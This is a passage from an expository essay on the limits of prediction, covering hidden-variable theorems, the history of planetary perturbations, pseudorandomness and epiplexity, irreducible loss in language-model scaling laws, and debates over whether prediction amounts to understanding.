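One objection is to Colbeck and Renner's definition of free choice. In Bohm's theory, Alice's choice of measurement can immediately affect hidden positions near Bob, outside her future light cone. Her choice is therefore not free by their definition, even though nothing forced it on her. They accept that in a world with a single universal time, we might require only that a choice be uncorrelated with anything earlier. Bohm's theory can satisfy this weaker condition, but their proof needs the stronger one, which they justify by appealing to relativity.

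*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) argues that it is also unclear what they mean by an extension of quantum theory. If experimenters could read Z, they could select the particles with Z = 0, which would give +1 three-quarters of the time. That would violate the quantum predictions, so assuming that quantum theory is always correct already nearly rules out a readable Z. If nobody can read Z, the theorem constrains what exists but has no bearing on what anyone could predict.

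Landsman found that a rigorous proof needs six assumptions, three of which he describes as purely technical. The proof for equal chances needs only one of these three, but extending it to unequal chances needs all three. These three hold in quantum theory itself, but he sees no strong reason why a hidden-variable theory should satisfy them. He concludes that the theorem restricts possible extensions of quantum theory but doesn't show that the theory is complete.

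These objections help defenders of hidden variables more than they help anyone who wants better predictions. When the outcomes are equally likely, hidden information that improved predictions would have to depend on distant measurements. If Bob could read it, Alice could send him messages faster than light by changing her measurement. So a predictor could beat the quantum probabilities in these experiments only if quantum theory were wrong or such messages were possible.

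### Uranus and Mercury

Most sciences have no theorem that limits how much hidden information could improve predictions. Scientists have a law that predicts fairly well, and they have to work out what causes the residuals, the differences between its predictions and what they observe. Nineteenth-century astronomers faced this problem twice with Newton's law of gravity, and the two cases turned out to have opposite explanations.

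By the mid-1840s, Uranus was about two arcminutes from the position Newton's law predicted, far more than measurement error could explain. Some astronomers wondered whether gravity behaved differently so far from the Sun. Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently assumed that the law was right and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. The residuals showed that Uranus had moved too fast until about 1822 and too slowly afterwards, as it would if it had caught up with a slower planet further out and then passed it. In September 1846, Johann Galle found Neptune within a degree of Le Verrier's predicted position.

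In 1859 Le Verrier reported that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun was moving around the Sun slightly faster than the known planets could explain. Later measurements put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century. He again proposed unseen matter, this time inside Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon claimed to have seen a planet there, and Le Verrier named it Vulcan. Nobody could confirm the sighting.

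In 1894 Asaph Hall showed that a small change to Newton's law would also account for the unexplained turning of Mercury's orbit. The earlier formula gives the angle between closest approaches as 360°/√(n + 3), so changing the exponent n from −2 to −2.00000016 adds about 0.104 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. But the same change would turn the Moon's orbit by an extra 139 arcseconds a century, which later work on the Moon's motion ruled out.

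Einstein solved the problem in 1915 with general relativity. In his theory, the closest point moves forward on each orbit by an angle, in radians, of

6πGM / [c²a(1 − e²)],

where G is the gravitational constant, M is the Sun's mass, c is the speed of light, and a and e are the average radius and the elongation of the orbit. For Mercury this also comes to 43 arcseconds a century, and Einstein had no adjustable number with which to make it fit.

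An astronomer could instead have put either planet's residuals down to chance. Suppose the measurement errors and the unexplained residuals both have a typical size of 2 arcseconds. Widening the forecast's bell curve from 2 to 2.8 arcseconds makes the forecast about right on average, but its loss is still half a bit per observation higher than if it had predicted the residuals. This difference would be the same whether the residuals came from an unseen planet, a wrong law or real chance, so we can't infer the cause from its size.

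Astronomers found the causes from other evidence: the pattern of the residuals, the motion of the Moon and a search with a telescope. Chance is a reasonable guess when there is no recognisable pattern, but the output of a good pseudorandom number generator also has no pattern that an observer with limited computing power could find. The lower limit on the loss for the electrons in diamond is much stronger evidence of chance, because it also covers patterns that nobody has thought of. Nobody has a comparable result for a planet, a storm or a page of text. For these, the belief that the remaining loss is due to chance rests on the fact that nobody has yet predicted them better.

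## How the limit depends on the predictor, and where it lies for text

Janus attributes a loss to chance in the laws once neither more observation nor more thinking can reduce it. One can stop reducing the loss long before the other does, as with a pseudorandom generator. This is a short deterministic program that turns a short string of random bits, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks like a series of coin tosses.

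### Enough data, too little computation

A little algebra is enough to predict some generators exactly. Suppose a generator multiplies its last number by a, adds c, and keeps the remainder after division by 101. An observer knows this rule but not a or c, and sees the numbers 5, 96 and 29. Someone who treats all 101 possible numbers as equally likely will lose log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits, on each new one. But the observer can eliminate c by subtracting each number from the next. The differences are 91 and −67, and −67 leaves the same remainder as 34. Only a = 37 turns 91 into 34, so c must be 12. The observer can then predict the next numbers, 75 and 60, with zero loss and no further data.

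Programmers who need numbers that resist this kind of attack use encryption. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of JAX, a machine-learning library that produces random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key.

Suppose the seed of such a generator has 256 bits and we have seen the first 276 bits of its output. A wrong seed matches all of them with a probability of about 2⁻²⁷⁶, and there are about 2²⁵⁶ wrong seeds, so the chance that any of them fits is about one in a million. The data therefore almost certainly determine the rest of the output. But no known method finds the seed much faster than trying one after another. A computer that tried 10¹⁸ seeds a second would need more than 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

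Cryptographers call a generator secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from true coin tosses with more than a negligible advantage. "Efficient" means taking a number of steps that is at most some fixed power of the seed's length. Finzi and colleagues cite Andrew Yao's 1982 result that a generator is secure exactly when no efficient predictor can guess its next bit noticeably better than by tossing a coin. Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. Their existence depends on that of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which modern cryptography also assumes exist.

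For a million bits of output from the 256-bit seed, a predictor with unlimited computation would have an expected total loss of at most 256 bits, or about 0.0003 bits per symbol. A predictor given the seed would have zero loss. One that had to finish its calculations within the lifetime of the universe would have a loss of about one bit per symbol, the same as for fair coin flips, however much output it was given.

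Whether janus's claim is true therefore depends on how much computation the predictor can use. For a predictor with unlimited computation, the generator's output contains almost no noise, and the claim is right to attribute nothing to chance. For a predictor limited to physically possible computation, one bit per symbol is irreducible even though the law is deterministic. Any loss that researchers measure comes from a physically limited predictor, so they can't conclude from it that the laws involve chance.

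### Why nobody can certify that a sequence is random

We might still hope to prove that no program, however slow, describes a given long sequence in fewer bits than the sequence itself contains. The length of the shortest program that prints a string is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. There are few short programs, so fewer than one string in a million of any given length has a program at least 20 bits shorter than itself. Almost every million-bit string is therefore practically incompressible.

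Yet we can't prove this of any particular million-bit string. Gregory Chaitin showed why in 1974. Suppose a system of mathematical proof could establish, for a specific string, that no program shorter than a million bits prints it. We could then write a program that goes through all possible proofs in order, stops at the first proof of such a statement, and prints that string. This program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number one million, which might take a few thousand bits, so its existence would contradict the statement proved. A system that proves only true statements therefore can't contain such a proof.

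The same argument works for any threshold greater than the length of the search program. According to Finzi and colleagues, the highest complexity anyone can prove for a specific string is often no more than a few thousand bits.

Once somebody has found a short description, we can easily check it by running the program and comparing its output with the string. It is therefore easier to find an upper bound on the limit of prediction than a lower one. If a model predicts new data with an average loss of 0.6 bits, the limit is probably no higher than 0.6, but the failure of every known model to do better doesn't show that 0.6 is the limit. The experiments on separated particles did put a lower bound on the loss, but they relied on assumptions about locality and free choice, and nobody could have derived that bound from the list of outcomes alone.

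### Dividing data into structure and noise

If the limit depends on computation, so does the division of data into what a learner can learn and what it has to treat as noise. Finzi and colleagues define both parts for an observer with a fixed amount of computing time. They start from the two-part code, which charges for a law as well as for its errors, and allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P must be able to calculate the probability of any possible dataset and to generate samples with those probabilities. For data X, the best program P* is the one that minimises

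|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length in bits and the second term is its expected log loss on the whole dataset. The two parts of the minimum are

S_T(X) = |P*| and H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)].

H_T is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks like noise to this observer. S_T is the epiplexity (short for epistemic complexity), which measures the structure the observer can extract.

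For example, suppose that a deterministic rule produces a million bits from a known starting state, and that only three programs are worth considering.

| Program | Length (bits) | Loss on the data (bits) | Total (bits) | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat every bit as a coin toss | 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,100 | 1 second |
| Use a catalogue of common patterns | 20,000 | 600,000 | 620,000 | 1 hour |
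| Run the true rule | 500 | 0 | 500 | 1,000 years |

For an observer with only a minute, the data are almost pure noise. An observer with a day will use the catalogue and find 20,000 bits of structure and 600,000 bits of noise. With unlimited time, the best program is the true rule, and the data contain 500 bits of structure and no noise. More time can never raise the total of structure and noise, but in this example the structure first grows and then shrinks.

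Coin tosses have a large time-bounded entropy and hardly any epiplexity, because a very short program describes them as well as any other program does. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator looks almost the same to an efficient observer. If the output has n bits and the best efficient test distinguishes it from coin tosses with advantage ε, its time-bounded entropy is more than n − 2 − nε bits, and its epiplexity is at most a constant plus nε. Its ordinary entropy is at most the length of the seed.

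Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate these quantities by training neural networks. Their simpler method subtracts the final loss from the loss at each training step and adds up the differences. A network trained on coin tosses never improves, and one trained on a simple repeating pattern learns it almost at once, so both get low scores. A network that keeps improving for a long time gets a high score. A more rigorous method trains one network on data generated by another and counts the bits needed to specify those data, given the learner's predictions. The simpler estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods tend to rank datasets similarly.

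### Learners that cannot run the rule

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a cell's next state depends only on itself and its two neighbours. Those three cells have eight possible patterns, so eight bits can specify any such rule. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on three of these rules, with rows of 64 cells. Given a random starting row, each network had to predict the row 48 steps later.

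Rule 15 sets each cell to the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the original pattern has moved 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and the researchers found little structure and little noise. Rule 30 produces chaotic patterns, and the networks made no progress on it, so the estimates showed maximum noise and no structure. Rule 54 produces patterns that move and collide. The networks' loss on it fell slowly throughout training, and the estimates showed moderate noise and a great deal of structure.

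An ordinary program can calculate all 48 steps of rule 30 in this task with 48 × 64 = 3,072 cell updates, far less arithmetic than a transformer needs for a single prediction. Finzi and colleagues' description of the output as intractable to predict with limited computation is therefore misleading here. The definition of time-bounded entropy allows any program, so the true value for this task is close to zero. The experiment measured how unpredictable the output is for a transformer that has to give its answer directly, and 48 updates that depend on one another are hard to fit into a transformer's fixed number of layers. Finzi and colleagues note that the definition can also be restricted to the models that a given training method can reach, and their estimates are easier to defend on that reading. The estimates also show that the limit depends on the kind of computation as well as the amount.

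In another experiment with rule 54, Finzi and colleagues compared networks that predicted the final row directly with networks that worked through the intermediate rows. When the computing budget was small, predicting directly gave the shorter total description, and as the budget grew, they found more structure in the networks. Beyond a certain budget, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the estimate of structure dropped sharply. They infer that these networks had probably learned to run the eight-bit rule.

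The Game of Life is a more familiar case. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. To find its position after 1,000 steps, one can apply the rule 1,000 times or remember how gliders move and shift it 250 cells diagonally. The second method is much faster, but it requires a catalogue of patterns and the results of their collisions, and this catalogue is far longer than the rule. Finzi and colleagues argue that a predictor with too little computation to run the rule would have to learn such a catalogue, although they haven't proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of emergence.

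A predictor may also have to learn skills that generating the data doesn't require. In an experiment with 32 cells and four steps of rule 30, Finzi and colleagues hid some of the starting cells from the network. A program can generate the data by applying the rule and leaving those cells out, but the network had to infer them from the part of the final row it had already seen. With h cells hidden, its total loss on the final row converged to h bits, the theoretical minimum. The computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with h, as if the network were checking all 2ʰ possibilities.

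The order of the data also affects the loss a network reaches. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written either as the moves followed by the final board, or as the board followed by the moves. For a predictor with unlimited computation, the total loss would be the same in either order. For the networks, it was higher with the board first, because recovering a game from its last position is much harder than working out the position from the moves. The networks given the board first also learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they were more accurate than the other networks at judging which side was ahead, and about equally good at solving chess puzzles.

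Natural data may likewise have a short description that nobody can use. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a program simulating the basic laws of physics might be a much simpler model of such data, but that no physical observer could ever run it. They say that, for practical purposes, we have to treat natural data as having a large amount of structure.

This is a problem for the stronger version of janus's argument. If the true law is too slow to run, a learner with limited compute gets its lowest loss from a longer description of the law's consequences, and must treat whatever that description fails to predict as noise. The problem is less serious when the recorded states are close together in time. One step of the Game of Life takes little compute, so a network can use the true rule to predict single steps, but probably not to predict a thousand steps ahead. Similarly, the weather network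 with a 24-hour step had less use for the fast physics of thunderstorms than the one with a one-hour step.

### The constant in a scaling law

For text, nobody has a program as cheap as the rule of a cellular automaton, and researchers estimate the limit by extrapolating from models they have trained. The usual formula comes from work by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022 and takes its name from their language model, Chinchilla:

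L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants chosen to fit the measured losses. The N term shrinks as models get larger, and the D term shrinks as they train on more text. E is the loss that would remain if both N and D became infinite, so researchers often call it the irreducible loss.

In *Scaling Laws for Code*, Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) show how much the estimated limit depends on the formula. They trained 117 models, with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters, on 2 to 128 billion tokens of computer code, and measured the losses on a private codebase that was not in the training data. Fitting the Chinchilla formula, which has five adjustable numbers, gave a limit of 0.2193. They then fitted Farseer, a more flexible formula with nine adjustable numbers, which lets the benefit of extra data depend on model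 size. This gave a limit of about 0.0000008.

The two formulas fitted the 117 results about equally well, with average errors of 1.03 per cent for Chinchilla and 0.82 per cent for Farseer. Luo and colleagues then trained three models with more computation than any of the others and compared their results with the formulas' predictions.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Measured loss | Chinchilla's prediction | Farseer's prediction |
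|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 | 0.2657 | 0.2593 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 | 0.2623 | 0.2535 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 | 0.2629 | 0.2558 |

Farseer did better each time, which is good evidence that it describes models of this size more accurately. But if Chinchilla's constant were the true limit, about 86 per cent of the best model's loss would be irreducible, whereas Farseer's formula implies that practically all of it would disappear with enough parameters and data.

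A much larger model could distinguish the two formulas. For a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 900 billion tokens, roughly all the code that Luo and colleagues had prepared, the fitted formulas predict losses of about 0.24 and 0.19. Even if Farseer's prediction for that model were correct, the limit might still be well above zero, because another formula could fit the new result and level off at a larger scale.

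Luo and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a limit near zero. A sequence of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a training set, even one with trillions of tokens. A context that long therefore almost always has only one continuation in the data, and the next token's entropy, calculated from the recorded frequencies, is then zero.

This argument applies to the training record but not to new code. A particular series of 4,095 coin tosses will also almost certainly occur only once in any record we could collect. The entropy of the next toss, calculated from the recorded frequencies, is then zero, but a predictor will still lose one bit on the next toss of a real coin. A lookup table of the training data would reach the limit that Luo and colleagues describe, but it would be useless on the private codebase where they measured their losses. The theoretical argument therefore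 gives no reason to prefer Farseer's limit, whatever the merits of its fit.

### How much of the text the model can see

Each limit also applies only to a particular amount of context. A model that sees the previous ten words can't use a name from three pages earlier, so its lowest possible loss is higher than that of a model that sees the whole book. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, write the entropy of the next token, given n earlier ones, as Hₙ. They assume that it approaches its final value as a power of the context length:

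Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^−γ.

Estimates of γ came from the losses of trained transformers at short context lengths, where training on more text barely changed the results. They were 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and 0.265 for a set of Wikipedia articles. If the Wikipedia pattern continued at longer contexts, halving the gap between the entropy and its final value would take about 14 times as much context. An entropy estimate from 1,000-token contexts could therefore be well above the limit for million-token contexts.

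A model needs a lot of training text before it can use distant words. Cagnetta and colleagues compare the strength of the correlation between tokens n places apart with the random error in measuring it, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√P for a training set of P tokens. A learner therefore needs about 100 times as much text to detect a correlation one tenth as strong. On their account, more training data lowers the loss mainly by letting the model use words from further back.

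Cagnetta and colleagues point out that the losses of trained models give only upper bounds on Hₙ. For both collections, their method predicts well how quickly the loss falls with more data. The method doesn't require the value of H∞, so its success is no evidence about where the limit lies.

### Estimates in bits per byte

Losses per token are hard to compare between models, because models divide text into tokens differently. Researchers therefore often divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text. An ordinary English letter, space or punctuation mark takes one byte. On one set of web pages, a token averaged about 4.7 bytes for Pythia, a family of openly released language models, and 4.9 for Delphi, another family. A loss of 0.6 bits per byte is therefore 2.8 bits per token for Pythia and 3.0 for Delphi. A constant fitted to losses per token also differs between models for this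 reason, even if they predict the text equally well.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, use an irreducible loss of 0.593 bits per byte for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They also trained their own small models to predict this text one byte at a time. Their results imply that combining several of the largest models, with 170 million parameters each, still gave a loss of about 1.0 bits per byte. On this estimate, about 40 per cent of that loss was reducible.

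For web pages collected in August 2026, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues use a lower value of about 0.46 bits per byte, with a range from 0.38 to 0.48. They chose recent pages because the models were less likely to have seen them in training. A model that has memorised a page can continue it with almost no loss, so its loss on that page is a poor measure of how predictable new writing is. The texts differ in other ways too, so the gap between 0.46 and 0.593 doesn't show that educational pages are inherently less predictable.

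The largest Delphi model, with 9.7 billion parameters, had a loss of 0.64 bits per byte on the recent pages. Its excess loss, which is how much it has left to learn, is 0.16 bits per byte if the limit is at the top of the range for those pages and 0.27 if it is at the bottom. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call uncertainty about the irreducible loss the most important limitation of their results.

Comparing models with each other can reveal part of the excess loss without an estimate of the limit. Three Delphi models of this size differed only in the random choices made during training. Combining their predictions lowered the loss from an average of 0.644 bits per byte to 0.628, so at least 0.016 bits per byte of the average model's loss was reducible. On the estimates above, that is at most a tenth of the whole excess. The rest comes from errors that the models share, which this comparison can't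 reveal.

Checking the models' probabilities against actual frequencies doesn't reveal those errors either. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to improve the predictions of 45 openly available models by adjusting their probabilities, without using any more information from the text. No adjustment reduced a model's loss by as much as 0.34 per cent. The smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, also gained little, yet its loss of 1.32 bits per byte was about twice that of the largest Delphi model. Like the forecaster who knew only how often it rains, the smallest model can give probabilities that match the frequencies and still fail to use much of the information that a better model would use.

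### What a writer's next word depends on

If researchers established that no feasible predictor could get below 0.5 bits per byte on new web pages, they would have measured how much of the text a reader with a certain amount of computation can't predict from what came before. The writer might find the same words quite predictable. For example, a phone number at the end of a page adds about 3.3 bits per digit to a reader's loss, or 33 bits for ten unknown digits, but adds nothing for its owner, who already knows the number.

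Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, divides this missing information into two kinds. The model must produce an output Y from an input X, without seeing some further context C. Majumdar defines a reliability ceiling as the share of the uncertainty about Y that X removes. If a document has 100 bits of uncertainty and the prompt removes 60, the ceiling is 0.6. Of the other 40 bits, perhaps 30 would disappear if the model could read the writer's notes. Majumdar calls these resolvable. The remaining 10 bits are subjective and depend on matters such as taste, for which Majumdar thinks there is no fixed correct answer.

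These two parts add up to the whole gap only if X and C together determine the output. Majumdar's division therefore counts all unpredictability as missing context, with no separate term for chance. This is reasonable for a writing task, but it means that even the subjective part doesn't measure physical randomness. There may be no correct adjective for a sunset in a novel, but something about the novelist's state when she wrote it may have made her choice likely.

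Many of a writer's choices also make no difference to what the text says or does. Majumdar notes that several programs can meet the same specification with different variable names and layouts. A next-token predictor incurs loss on each of these choices, even if it models the task perfectly. The loss on code therefore depends on the programmer's naming habits as well as on anything we would count as a law of programming.

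Some text contains pseudorandom numbers directly. Finzi and colleagues give the example of configuration files full of randomly generated access keys. A key of 32 hexadecimal digits adds 128 bits to a predictor's loss, and reading more text will not reduce that. If a secure generator produced the key, its seed and a deterministic rule fixed every digit.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories in TinyStories, so the law behind this text is known to exist as a program. Someone with the models, the prompts and the random seeds could in principle reproduce every story. A reader who has only the stories still finds the next word partly unpredictable, as in text written by people.

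## Whether good prediction amounts to understanding

Even if a model reached the lowest loss that its data and computing power allowed, we could still ask whether it understood anything. Sutskever thinks that good prediction requires understanding. Others equate understanding with compression or explanation, and one physicist holds that physics offers only correct expectations. We can compare these views using the history of planetary astronomy. Brahe recorded the planets' positions for two decades, Kepler found that Brahe's records fitted ellipses, and Newton derived the ellipses from a force.

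### Sutskever's detective story

In March 2023 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutskever that a model trained to predict what people write could at best match people. Sutskever disagreed, saying that "predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality." He argued that to compress the statistics of text, a model has to capture what produces them, including people's thoughts and feelings. He thought it might then be able to predict what somebody wiser than any living person would write.

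Sutskever's best-known example is a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to name the murderer, and the model has to predict the name. He told Spencer Greenberg in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022) that an attentive reader might narrow the choice to two or three suspects, and that a model that did so would have understood something significant about the plot. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), the transcript of a conversation with Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, he calls text a projection of the world. He also recalls an early OpenAI network that learned to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether a review was favourable.

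The argument also needs the premise that no shortcut achieves the same loss. Suppose the novel has ten suspects. A model that gives each suspect equal probability has a loss of 3.32 bits on the culprit's name. A model that uses only the conventions of the genre might favour one suspect and be right 40 per cent of the time, which lowers its expected loss to 2.87 bits. A model that had solved the mystery would have almost no loss. The shortcut therefore doesn't achieve the same loss, and Sutskever's premise holds for the name.

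It is much less secure for the novel as a whole. A novel of 100,000 words has about 550,000 characters, so at 0.6 bits per byte the total loss is around 330,000 bits. Solving the mystery reduces that by less than a thousandth of one per cent, and a model could achieve the same reduction by predicting commas slightly better. A low average loss is therefore weak evidence that a model can follow a plot. A low loss on murderers' names in novels the model has never seen would be much better evidence.

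Sutskever conceded to Greenberg that understanding is a nebulous concept, and said that prediction is useful because we can measure and improve it. That is a good reason to train on predictive loss, but a low loss can mislead us about understanding when a model can predict well by using a shortcut.

Kepler's ellipses are such a shortcut. Jupiter and Saturn attract each other, which moves Jupiter up to about 20 arcminutes and Saturn up to about 50 from where fixed ellipses would put them, in a cycle of roughly 900 years. Over two decades, this shift looks almost exactly like a slightly different orbital speed, so an ellipse fitted to Saturn's positions over that time would absorb nearly all of it. The remaining error would be about 0.1 arcminutes, far below Brahe's measurement errors. Over several centuries the ellipses fail badly, and a predictor needs the force between the planets. A longer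 and more precise record can therefore stop a shortcut from working, which partly supports Sutskever, since models keep training on more text.

### Compression and the stenographer

Chaitin, who showed that nobody can prove a long string to be random, also coined the slogan "comprehension is compression". *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) traces how computer scientists took up this idea while most philosophers ignored it. An exception was Daniel Wilkenfeld, who argued in 2018 that a person understands something to the extent that she can generate useful information about it from a shorter description. Kepler, for example, condensed two decades of astronomical records into three laws.

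But a stenographer could also shorten Brahe's catalogue, by abbreviating the terms that recur in it, without learning anything about the planets. Suppose the catalogue has 1,000 nightly sentences about Mars, each 60 characters long at 8 bits a character. The stenographer can shorten each sentence from 480 bits to 14.4 by keeping only the angle. Kepler's ellipse, under our earlier assumptions, shortens it further to 3.65 bits. The stenographer therefore achieves 98 per cent of the total saving without being able to predict where Mars will be tomorrow.

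Wilkenfeld could reply that only Kepler's version generates useful information about nights that Brahe didn't record. That seems right, but then the evidence of Kepler's understanding is his new predictions, and the brevity of his version is secondary.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that people can compress the same data by grasping very different things, as the stenographer did with patterns in the notation and Kepler did with patterns in the motion. Even a program that makes .zip files exploits repeated strings and common symbols, which is why Delétang and colleagues could use an ordinary file compressor to generate crude new data. We therefore have to ask how much of a language model's compression comes from grammar and how much from the events the text describes.

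A short theory can also be awkward to use. Logicians can define "and", "or" and "if" in terms of a single connective meaning "not both", but writing "A if and only if B" then takes twelve letters and eleven connectives. Queloz and Beckmann call this a false economy for everyday reasoning, though finding that one connective is enough was an advance in understanding logic.

On Queloz and Beckmann's own account, somebody understands a subject if she has a mental model of how its parts are related. A mechanic knows, for example, that a faulty thermostat can stop the coolant from circulating and so make the engine overheat. Such a model makes prediction possible, and this allows compression, because we needn't store what we can predict. They therefore call compression the shadow of understanding.

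On one account, understanding is deeper when the model is more compact, predicts more accurately and covers more. Suppose Kepler's laws take 450 bits to state and Newton's take 500, so Kepler's are shorter if we only want to describe the planets. If we also want to cover the tides, the Moon and falling objects, and each needs a separate 400-bit rule, then Kepler's laws plus those rules take 1,650 bits, while Newton's laws cover everything in 500.

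In a variant of minimum description length, Queloz and Beckmann write the aim of a learner as minimising

L(D | M) + λL(M),

where the two terms are again the bits for the data and the bits for the model, but D stands for future data and λ is the importance of keeping the model M short. Training purely for accuracy corresponds to λ = 0. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network has 109 million parameters, or about 1.7 billion bits at two bytes each, compared with 600 bits for our ellipse. When λ = 0, the smallest gain in accuracy is enough to justify the larger model.

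People can't work with such models, because ours have to fit into memory and be usable in thought. We also have to show others that they can trust us and teach them what we know. Queloz and Beckmann argue that these social needs push human understanding towards a few clear principles. A system trained only for accuracy has no such needs, so they expect it to reach "opaque understanding", in which a model predicts well but is too complicated for anyone to state.

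This is a plausible account of why large networks are so hard to interpret, although Queloz and Beckmann don't test how much of the simplicity of human theories comes from social needs and how much from limited memory. Their term also covers two different cases. A network could contain Newton's law in a form that nobody has yet deciphered, or it could contain an enormous collection of special cases. Both networks might predict the recorded orbits equally well, but only the first would contain the mechanism that janus's stronger claim requires.

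### Explaining and predicting

The linguist Noam Chomsky objects to statistical models of language because, he argues, science aims to find principles that explain why the data are as they are, not just to match the data. On this view, a machine that correctly extended Brahe's tables to every future year would leave unanswered the main question of astronomy, which is why the planets move as they do.

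Peter Norvig, a computer scientist and for many years a research director at Google, replied that science needs both theories and accurate descriptions of the facts. He also regards a model's practical success as evidence, though not proof, that it has captured something true.

The history of astronomy gives Norvig some support. Kepler abandoned an early theory of Mars because it missed some of Brahe's positions by 8 arcminutes, so he could not have made progress without caring how well his theory fit the data. Newton's work also makes it hard to separate describing from explaining. His law explained the ellipses, but he declined to propose a cause for gravity itself. If a theory had to explain its own basic regularities, Newton's would not count as an explanation either.

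In 2010 the statistician Galit Shmueli argued that the model that predicts best may not be the one that explains best. One reason is that data are limited. Suppose an undiscovered planet shifts Mars by a typical 0.1 arcminutes, and measurement errors are typically 2 arcminutes. Leaving the planet out adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the expected squared error. Including it means estimating the strength of its pull, and in the simplest case, estimating one number from n records adds about 2²/n. With 100 records this is 0.04, so the model without the planet predicts better even though it is false. Including the planet improves predictions only with more than 400 records.

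This conflict disappears with unlimited data, which janus's counting argument assumes. It remains for real models in situations that are rare in their training data, where a false but simpler rule may well have the lower loss.

The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that scientists should find the theories they use intelligible, which means roughly that they can see what a theory implies without a full calculation. For example, an astronomer who knows Newton's law can see that a passing star would disturb the outermost planets more than the inner ones. But intelligibility depends partly on what people are used to. Christiaan Huygens and Gottfried Leibniz found attraction across empty space absurd, while later physicists worked with it comfortably. So the fact that nobody can interpret a network today is poor evidence about what it contains.

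Queloz and Beckmann report that de Regt (2009) equated understanding a phenomenon with having an explanation of it. They prefer to say that understanding is having the model, and that explaining is trying to pass it on to someone else. This fits our experience of scientists who understand their subject very well but can't explain it clearly in lectures. It also means that a network could understand something that neither it nor anyone else could explain.

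### Nothing beyond expectations

Chomsky assumes in his objection that physics aims at more than correct expectations. The physicist Markus Müller (2026), in *Algorithmic Idealism*, gives up this assumption. He wants physics to answer "what should I believe to experience next?" instead of "what is the case in the world?" One of his reasons is that physicists agree about how to calculate the outcomes of quantum measurements but not about what exists between them. Another is that the facts about the world don't always settle what to expect. He imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan her brain and simulate it on a computer. Her doctor can describe exactly what the computer will do, but this doesn't tell her whether she will wake up in the simulation.

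Müller proposes two postulates. The first is that everything about an observer's future depends on her "self state", the pattern of information that she is at a given moment. The second is that the chance of each possible next state is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it. In his simplest version, a self state is a string of bits that grows by one bit at a time, and Solomonoff's predictor supplies the probability of each new bit. Müller thus treats as the law itself the predictor we introduced earlier as an ideal way to learn an unknown law.

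To argue that this agrees with ordinary physics, he imagines dividing everything within a kilometre of sea level into cubes a billionth of a metre wide, about 10⁴⁵ of them, and recording what each contains. The record would include fossils, films and libraries. Scientists with enough computing power could work out the laws of physics from it and predict how it would change. The convergence theorem implies that Solomonoff's predictor would do the same in the long run, provided a program could calculate the true probabilities.

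This leaves the question of why an observer should find herself in what looks like a world with simple laws. Müller's answer is a second theorem. Take any computable law μ whose shortest program has K(μ) bits. If a string grows according to Solomonoff's probabilities, then with a probability of at least

2^(−K(μ)),

those probabilities will converge to the ones that μ gives. For a law of 10 bits the limit is about one in a thousand, and for a law of 20 bits it is about one in a million. The observer can then treat her experiences as if μ governed an external world that contained her. Müller says that such a world is real but not fundamental.

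On this view, Newton improved on Kepler only by giving us correct expectations about more experiences. We needn't ask whether the Sun really pulls on the planets, and a perfect predictor would have everything physics can provide. The view goes further than van Fraassen's empiricism, which allows that there may be facts about unobservable things even if we never need to believe in them.

Good prediction therefore amounts to understanding for an ideal predictor, but not for a trained model, which may still make wrong predictions about situations outside its training data. Müller also does not recommend using Solomonoff's predictor in place of physical laws in practice.

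Müller's explanation of simple laws is also open to Sterkenburg's objection to Occam's razor. The method of induction he chose already favours short programs, so it isn't surprising that simple laws come out as more likely. Müller accepts only predictions that hold for every choice of universal computer, which removes the dependence on one programming language but not the preference for short programs. He acknowledges that an observer in the simplest version of the theory can never forget anything, and he is still looking for a version without this defect. Some of the theory's most striking predictions, such as the patient's chance of waking up, could be checked only by the patient herself.

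### Tests that could separate the positions

No experiment will decide whether the Sun really pulls on the planets or whether that idea is only a useful way to predict their elliptical orbits. But a predictor that has merely fitted its data should fail some tasks that one with a deeper model would pass. The achievements of Brahe, Kepler and Newton differ in this way.

| Question | Brahe's records | Kepler's laws | Newton's laws |
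|---|---|---|---|
| Where will Mars be next month? | No answer | Correct position | Correct position |
| How long does a new planet take to orbit, at four times the Earth's distance from the Sun? | No answer | 8 years | 8 years |
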